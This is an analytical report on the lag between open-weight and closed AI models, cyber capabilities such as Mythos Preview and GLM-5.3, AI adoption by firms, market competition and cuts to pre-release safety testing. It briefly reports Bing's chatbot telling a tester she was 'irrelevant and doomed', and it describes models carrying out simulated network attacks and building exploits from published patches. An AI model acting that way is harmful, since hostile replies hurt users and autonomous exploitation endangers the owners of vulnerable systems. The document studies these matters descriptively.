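
| Published | What Epoch compared | How far behind open-weight models were |
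|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The general lag may have grown slightly, from three months to four. These figures don't show that it doubled in a year, because the first is an average over nearly three years and the last two cover particular skills.

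Epoch AI's scores suggest that four months is somewhat low. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Most of the difference between the two estimates probably arises because the four-month figure counts near ties as catching up. Six or seven months is therefore a better guide for someone waiting for an open-weight model that fully matches today's best.

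The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures also roughly show how far China is behind. American open-weight models are further behind than Chinese ones. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The leading American companies follow each other much more closely, and none can count on a lead of even a few months over the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI with 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google's previous model, released in early September, had scored 157, so Google closed most of the gap in about six weeks.

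### Why the estimates disagree

Lags are longer on tests whose questions developers can't see. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Each lag ran from when a closed model first passed a score threshold, usually set every five percentage points, to when an open-weight model passed it. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed in September 2024, so each counted as a lag of 4.3 months. Lags were shortest around January 2025 and have since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

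The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch gives a similar reason why its own estimate may be too low. Models trained this way will disappoint customers whose work differs from the tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be closer to the figure from private tests, or longer.

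The private figure may be too high for other reasons. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies run the models badly. Developers of closed models had also had some exposure to certain "private" benchmarks, which could have raised their models' scores. All the reasoning benchmarks were private, so part of the difference may come from the subject rather than secrecy.

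The measured lag also depends on which skills a test covers. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated its lag in two ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and to tasks where the model acts as an agent. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on scaling01's own estimate of its ECI score. Kimi K3 was among the best models at web design, but it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on Epoch's test of advanced mathematics.

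Moonshot's own results showed little of these weaknesses. The company published scores on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or agentic tasks. None tested cyber skills or the use of very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them.

All these comparisons also measure leads from too late a date, because developers use their models before anyone else can. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of about the same general ability, on 9 June. Its staff may therefore have had a model this capable three and a half months before ordinary customers did, though the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

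Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so release delays partly cancel out when comparing them with American companies. The blogger thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to their true lead. Firms that buy AI can ignore unreleased models, since their competitors can't buy them either. But these models matter a great deal to developers, who can use them for research as soon as they exist.

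### When the lag shrinks but the gap doesn't

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were taking less time to match the cyber skills of the best closed models. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. Two released in 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind.

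The lower end of that range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from longer exercises in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack on a simulated company network. In one exercise, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers these exercises weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack cyber skill or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

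A follower can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures ability by the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means the leader can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the follower can. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, so the gap in ability hasn't narrowed.

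This depends on whether progress sped up. AISI believes it did, but the February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024. If task length had been doubling every 4.7 months all along, the older lag would have meant that the leading model could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as its followers could, and followers would have since come closer in ability as well as in time.

### How long Anthropic's lead in cyber skills lasted

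Mythos Preview and another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a clear lead in a dangerous skill, and other developers began to catch up within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff gain access to a version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and restricts it to defenders of important software through Project Glasswing |
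| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which AISI finds to be at a similar level |
| Soon after | A newer version of Mythos Preview moves ahead again in AISI's tests |
| June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that is still well behind |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, at first only for selected security partners |
| 17 September | The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3, by now an open-weight model |
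| 29 September | Anthropic announces that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" |

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI roughly matched it with GPT-5.5. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Training a large model takes months, so OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in that time. The two companies must have been working towards the same level at the same time.

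Anthropic regained the lead without announcing a new model. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. The model completed the first in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A developer that is still training a model can therefore pull ahead again soon after its competitors catch up.

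Open-weight models took longer, and it is debatable whether they had caught up by the autumn. In June, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, but CAISI judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Its successor, GLM-5.3, was much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported results from the developer, Z.ai, in which GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws but came behind both on a test of exploiting them.

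Anthropic's own researchers then judged that GLM-5.3 had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, describing both models as strong at developing complete attacks without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). By that standard, open-weight models took a little over five months to match Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 does somewhat less well on independent measures. It scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index, above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, considers it comparable to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest openly available model it had tested, though still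 behind the leaders. The model completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

By these scores, no open-weight model had fully matched Mythos Preview six months after its announcement, while the best closed models had reached 171. But an attacker needs only a model good enough to break into a particular system, so the relevant date for defenders is probably the earlier one, when such a model becomes available.

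### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted about two weeks, but OpenAI also had safeguards and could refuse customers. Defenders had roughly five months before anyone could download and modify a model with similar skills. In the first weeks of that period, Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws, far faster than people could fix them.

A repair protects only the users who install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to exploit flaws in Firefox from repairs that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A defender who gains five months can therefore lose some of that time by distributing updates slowly.

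Nobody knows how much harm the delay prevented. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. Then came a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

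Neither the quiet September nor the busy October shows whether the restriction worked. GLM-5.3 may have done little harm at first because the restriction had given defenders five months to fix the worst flaws. A rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are finding more flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Measuring the benefit would require knowing how many flaws attackers would have found and used if defenders had not fixed them between April and September.

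### What speeds catch-up

Followers can learn from the leader without repeating all its work. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because a company can then commit to a method it might otherwise have considered a gamble. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power to train its reasoning model, R1, as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

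Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. But this helps leaders as well as followers. Companies with more computing power can hire people from smaller companies, and they read the papers those companies publish. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

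A follower can gain more through *distillation*, in which it sends a rival's leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch, about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

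Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower get by with several times less computing power. Distillation works less well when the new model is small. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly, while a model with 32 billion parameters that had learned from it scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests they trained for than on other work, which may be one reason open-weight models look stronger on public benchmarks.

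Improving an existing model can be much faster than building a new one. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2 and said that "every gain comes from post-training" (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from a huge body of text. So a developer with a good base model may be able to close a large gap in a few months, at least in skills like coding and cybersecurity, where a computer can check the answers.

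Access also widens as models become cheaper to run. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run in data centres. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long cyber exercises cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was much less capable, but a user can make many more attempts with it for the same money.

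### What slows it

The biggest obstacle to catching up is computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Most of this money pays for experiments rather than the final training of a model. A follower that knew exactly what the leader did could skip many of the experiments, but MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final training, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

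Copying also takes time. Suppose a follower understands a new method on the day the leader releases it, but its next training run takes three months. The leader has those three months to improve further, so the follower will still be behind when it finishes. To overtake the leader, it would need a better idea of its own or more computing power. Epoch doubts that followers have better ideas more often than leaders, since OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ones, including the first reasoning models and the basic design of today's language models.

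Epoch concluded in April 2026 that copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and that China was unlikely to narrow the gap much within two or three years, partly because of American limits on chip exports. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, had suggested that the gap might be widening. The later evidence is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag on release than any other major open-weight model for which Raschka gives a figure, but the leading closed model was well ahead again within a month.

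Secrecy also slows followers. A developer can publish less, and it can keep its best model from the public, which makes distillation much harder but means the model earns little. Anthropic gave up ordinary sales of Mythos Preview for two months, until it released Fable 5. It restricted the model because of the danger, but the restriction would also have made it harder for competitors to learn from the model's outputs.

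### Whether automated research could lengthen leads

Using AI to build better AI lengthens a lead only if the leader gets more out of the tools than followers, who get the same ones later. Greater computing power could make that possible, because a company with ten times as many chips can run many more automated researchers at once and test more of their ideas. Epoch therefore expects automated research to widen the gap in capability, perhaps within a few years, even if the gap in computing power stays the same. In April 2026 it thought AI's effect on research so far was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

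Whether a follower catches up depends on how quickly it develops each new generation of models compared with the leader. Suppose a follower is three months behind and the leader takes six months per generation. If the follower takes eight months because it can run fewer AI researchers, it will be five months behind after one generation and seven after two. If it takes five months because it can copy what worked and skip what failed, it will be two months behind after one generation and level after three. Automated research makes computing power more valuable, which favours the leader, but followers can still learn from whatever the leader reveals.

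The leader might then reveal less. Today a developer has to sell its best model to pay for the next one, and selling it gives competitors a chance to learn from it. A company whose model was worth more for doing research than as a product would have a reason to keep it private, and competitors would lose that shortcut, the most useful one they have. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview for months before the public had anything similar. That was a small example of a leader keeping a model private, though it doesn't show that the model made Anthropic's research faster.

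Research in general is still hard to automate completely. Epoch, which studies AI, gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks, so for now a follower that relied on its own models for research would have worse tools as well as fewer of them. However, Epoch doesn't build AI, and companies that train models have more of the kind of work that AI does well. Kimi K3 was already among the best at one such job, writing the low-level code that makes experiments run efficiently on AI chips.

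If automated research were already lengthening leads, followers should be taking longer to catch up. Raschka's figures for the leading open-weight models show no such trend. The lag on release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro that November. Lags on private benchmarks have grown since January 2025, but training towards public tests is a more likely cause than automated research, because companies had automated little of their research for much of that time. Neither kind of figure includes unreleased models, where a lead from automated research would probably appear first.

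## Whether early adopters and market leaders keep their gains

Most firms that use AI buy it from the same few developers. An early adopter therefore stays ahead only if it learns to use the models in ways its competitors can't soon match.

### How many firms use AI

About a quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI.

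Other surveys produced very different results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses another way of counting. These are their figures for the United States in the winter of 2025–26.

| What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
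| The same, but weighting each firm by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Workforce employed at firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% |

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up only 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so a survey's result depends on whether it counts firms or workers. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to 78%, although Allen thinks this kind of difference matters most.

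Most of the remaining difference must come from the surveys' questions, who answers them and which firms take part. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". When it began asking about any business function, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, to about two and a half times its previous level. Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI.

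Many more employees also use AI occasionally than use it regularly. In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May, but that it took up only 6.3% of all working hours. Few of a company's competitors may have changed much about how they work, so a director could be wrong to conclude from the 78% figure that the adoption race is nearly over.

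### What adopters have gained

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. If they are right, an average firm that ignored AI until 2029 would be at a disadvantage, but one unlikely to put it out of business.

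The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. Most reported no effect, even though McKinsey's respondents seem unusually keen on AI (88% of the organisations in its 2025 survey used it).

Workers are more positive. Their estimates in the survey Nordqvist describes imply that AI saves 2.2% of all working hours, or about 20 minutes for every hour they spend using it. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Time at Work* that half of the hours saved go to 8% of workers. Not all workers keep the time they save. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% say their employer has expected more work since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

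Two 2026 studies of programmers show that extra work is not necessarily worth much to the firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they submitted per person did double, and the company didn't later reverse a larger share of them. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, and that downloads did not keep pace. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. When many firms release more software and customers download little more, each release attracts fewer customers on average.

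Company accounts give a more favourable picture. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, studied Italian firms with at least 50 employees. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared how results had changed since 2022 at the 11% of firms that used AI in 2024 and the 33% that said it wasn't important to their business. Return on assets rose about half a percentage point more among users, and value added per employee, a measure of productivity, rose 5.2% more.

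These estimates may include gains that AI didn't cause. The survey didn't ask when firms had started using AI, so the study treats 2023 as the first year for all of them. The survey also gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI. The analysis accounts for events that affect a whole sector, but it uses only four sectors, so drug companies and furniture makers both count as manufacturing. If high-technology manufacturers did well in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, the method could attribute part of their gains to AI. Ropele and Tagliabracci checked whether the two groups had followed similar trends before 2023, which makes this error less likely but can't rule it out.

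Some of the gain may also go to customers. The Italian firms that used AI planned price increases 0.4 percentage points smaller than those of other firms, though their past prices showed no clear difference. In Menkhoff's German experiment, firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors also used it. Such competition could explain why AI makes firms more productive but not much more profitable.

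### Do early adopters pull away?

The consultancy BCG scored more than 600 listed American companies on the AI tools they have, how widely they use them and how many of their staff have AI skills. Only 6% qualified as leaders. The leaders' shareholder returns over three years were 9.3 percentage points above the median, after adjusting for industry. BCG attributes the difference to faster sales growth and wider profit margins, not to investors' enthusiasm for AI. It also found that revenue per employee began to grow faster at these companies in late 2022 and the gap then widened, as one would expect if early adopters extend their lead.

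The companies just below the leaders had returns only 0.6 points above the median. They scored about as well as the leaders on tools and deployment, but the leaders' score for skilled staff was nearly three times as high. BCG concludes that tools have become a commodity because "every company can buy the same AI products from the same vendors". This suggests that buying AI early is not enough. Skilled staff are harder to copy, but a company already growing quickly can afford more of them, so the leaders' success may have produced their high scores.

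The general problem is *selection*, which means that firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms in ways that affect their results. Suppose that AI has no effect on growth, and that half of all firms are well run and grow by 4% a year while the rest grow by 2%. If 60% of the well-run firms adopt AI and only 20% of the others do, adopters will grow by 3.5% on average and non-adopters by about 2.7%, so AI will appear to raise growth by about 0.8 percentage points. Comparing each firm with others in its own industry, as BCG did, doesn't solve this, because every industry has well-run and badly run firms.

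Good evidence shows that such differences exist. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, found that better-managed British firms were more likely to use AI in 2023. Yotzov and colleagues found more use among younger and more productive firms. Similarly, Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that American employees who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already.

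Poquiz and Nguyen found no sign that AI users were ahead in productivity in 2023, but that was very early, when only 10% of the firms in their main survey used AI. The most direct evidence on whether gains last comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, which covers Ireland from 2013 to 2024. It matched AI adopters with similar firms and followed both over time. On average the gains were small, slow to arrive and short-lived, though some groups of firms did better. Much of that period came before today's generative AI, so the results may be a poor guide to firms that adopt current models.

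Early adopters might also stay ahead by learning from experience. Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. Training probably helps, although employers may choose to train the people whose work suits AI best. But a late adopter can also train its staff and hire people who learned elsewhere.

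Large firms may have a more durable advantage than early ones. In Britain, 44% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 26% of those with fewer than 50, and the gap had grown since 2023. Ropele and Tagliabracci cite a study of European firms by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, in which productivity gains went mostly to medium-sized and large firms. A large firm can spread the cost of specialists and software over more work, whenever it adopts AI.

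### The case for moving second

In *The Second Mover Advantage*, also published by BCG, Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner (2026) argue that companies that invested in AI before 2025 paid too much for immature technology. They say companies investing in 2025 and 2026 get better tools at a much lower price and can have a first application running in three to six months instead of eighteen. They expect companies that invest from 2027 onward to get the same tools but no advantage, because everyone else will have them.

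They calculate the reward from investing in AI as

value realised × differentiation − cost of entry,

where differentiation is how far the technology still sets a firm apart from its competitors. They give no measured values and describe their curves as "directionally illustrative". The made-up numbers below show how the formula works.

| When the firm invests | Value realised | Differentiation | Cost | Reward |
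|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.42 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.28 |
| Last | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

In this example, the last firm to adopt AI gains almost nothing, even though AI works best and costs least by then. This is because the formula multiplies the value of AI by differentiation, so savings that competitors also enjoy add almost nothing to the result. In reality, a firm that cuts its costs late is still better off than if it had never cut them.

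The argument for hurrying is also hard to reconcile with the argument against going first. If cheap, ready-made products let second movers overtake pioneers within months, later firms should be able to overtake the second movers in the same way. Levin and colleagues expect AI-led software development to become standard within two or three years, yet they also expect those who start now to gain an advantage that latecomers can't replicate. To support both claims, they would need to identify something that second movers acquire and that nobody can buy later.

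Their strongest figure is that companies which have integrated AI throughout their operations are more than four times as likely to see a significant effect on profit as companies still running pilots. But firms usually expand the projects that work and leave the rest as pilots, so there would be a gap even if timing made no difference.

BCG's two findings don't contradict each other, because the 6% are the companies that score highest now, not those that started first. Neither finding shows that starting early helps. BCG earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has a reason to tell those that haven't started that they are just in time, and *The Second Mover Advantage* advises its readers to "go all-in".

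The reasons firms gave for adopting early also did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by the news site TechInformed.

### Is one developer winning?

If the market for AI models were winner-take-most, most revenue would go to the company with the best model, its competitors would shrink or leave, and it could then keep prices well above costs.

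OpenAI, which was first to a mass market, is still large and growing fast. The Wall Street Journal put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The Next Web reported that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. With this growth four years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI has done better than most of the pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied.

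But OpenAI is spending like a company that still has to compete for its position. Its adjusted operating loss in that quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Its annualised revenue had also barely changed in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to show that customers are leaving.

Market shares are difficult to compare because companies count revenue differently. In September many outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. Axios later explained that this figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts its revenue. The choice of method changes OpenAI's reported revenue by about $20 billion, enough to change which company ranks higher. Google's AI revenue is even harder to compare because it sells AI as part of its search engine, office software and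 cloud services.

AI companies overtake each other in model quality far more often than large customers change suppliers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November. If a small lead in quality brought most of the market, revenue should have shifted just as sharply. Cursor users do switch that readily, but elsewhere habit and contracts probably slow customers down. This protects a company that has lost the lead, but also makes it harder for the new leader to profit from it.

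Prices have fallen steeply. Levin and colleagues report that running a leading language model cost about $30 per million tokens in 2021, while a capable one cost less than $2 in 2024 and costs 25 cents or less now. They attribute this to better chips, smaller models and competition. A company with captive customers could have kept more of these savings. However, companies that planned to raise prices after winning customers would also be likely to charge little and take large losses at first. A better test will be whether customers stay when a leading developer raises its prices.

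Open-weight models limit how far a market leader could raise its prices. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Their examples, according to The Record, included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs warned that removing these models later would take years. They had reason to stress the difficulty because they were arguing for restrictions. If they are right, companies can become dependent even on a model they download for free. The model's developer would gain less from that dependence than the owner of a closed model would, because customers can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

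There is little sign so far of a single winner among developers. Three or four large companies could still come to dominate the market, with newcomers unable to challenge them because most firms can't afford to train models. Those companies would be highly profitable, but a firm could become one of them without having been first.

### Chips and cloud computing

The companies that supply developers face much less competition. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are far larger than their Western competitors.

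Much of the money in AI now goes to suppliers like these. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, about twenty times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Developers and cloud companies must pay for chips and data centres before they know whether customers will cover the cost, whereas a chip designer gets paid when it delivers.

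Early leads have lasted longer in chips and cloud computing. Nvidia released software for programming its chips in 2007, long before most of its rivals took AI seriously, and programmers who have built their systems around it find it hard to switch. Amazon started renting out computing power in 2006 and was still the largest cloud company in 2025. But pioneers can lose their lead even in a field that requires enormous factories and scarce expertise. TSMC overtook Intel in making advanced chips after Intel had led the industry for decades.

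These suppliers also have more ways to profit than a company that only develops models. Under its 2023 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft got a large share of any future OpenAI profits as well as OpenAI's cloud business. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and develops models, so it can earn money from AI even when customers prefer a competitor's model. Its chips and Amazon's also give developers an alternative to Nvidia. A cloud company that offers several developers' models charges for computing power whichever model the customer chooses, so it doesn't need to predict which will be best next month.

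## Whether competition has reduced caution in releasing AI

No developer has won the market so far, but developers may still hurry if they believe that an early lead will last. To find out whether competition has made them less careful, we can ask the same questions about each release or change of policy:

- What safeguard did the company normally use?
- What did it cut, and what did it keep?
- Is there evidence that competition was the reason?
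- Did harm follow?

A company can take a bad risk and be lucky, so a lack of harm doesn't show that it was careful.

### The chatbots of 2023

Microsoft and Google both had staff who reviewed AI products for possible harm. Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reproduces much of an April 2023 New York Times report that drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees. In 2022, ethicists and other staff at Microsoft warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023.

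A more specific warning had also come from testing in India, where the chatbot told a user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", according to a Microsoft forum post described in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023). American users got similar replies after the launch. Microsoft had filtered the chatbot's output and limited the first release, but it capped use at five chats per session and 50 per day only after these replies, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. A cap is easy to impose, and Microsoft could have imposed one before the launch.

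The New York Times report attributes the two companies' haste to the race. Its most striking evidence is an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later. Schillace wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, even if its head start is sometimes a matter of weeks. He sent the email in March, after the Bing launch, so it shows the mood at Microsoft but can't explain the decision to launch. He probably overestimated the advantage of going first, since few of the pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied still led their markets.

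There is evidence that competition put pressure on Google's review process. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its assessment of potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Two Google reviewers then tried to stop the company's chatbot, Bard, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, but Google released it anyway. The known harm from both chatbots was mostly false or hostile answers, and embarrassment for their makers. Meta employees also wrote memos urging their company to approve AI products faster.

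Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon also shrank their "responsible AI" teams around this time, but competition is a weaker explanation here. Technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the previous year (Fortune, 2023), so these four may just have been cutting costs.

### Testing at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI introduced a Preparedness Framework, under which it tests new models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as making biological weapons. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply it. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI fit the tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One person familiar with the matter said, "We basically failed at the process."

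OpenAI did keep several safeguards. It rehearsed the tests for weeks, arranged for human evaluators in different cities, and planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. It also held back some multimedia features. A member of the preparedness team said a week was enough to finish the tests but admitted the timing was "squeezed". The short schedule mainly reduced the time to think about the results. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time for the review.

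The people quoted in the report blamed the launch date rather than a rival. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that Google influenced the date. But companies also rush to meet deadlines when they have no close competitor. GPT-4o is not known to have caused a catastrophe of the kind the tests were meant to detect.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and that one current tester called the change "reckless". Both summaries link the cuts to OpenAI's efforts to stay ahead of competitors.

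At least part of the change may have a more innocent explanation. Four days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up. A small update to a model that OpenAI has already tested may need less testing than GPT-4 did. But OpenAI may be releasing updates so often because its rivals do, in which case competition would still be part of the cause.

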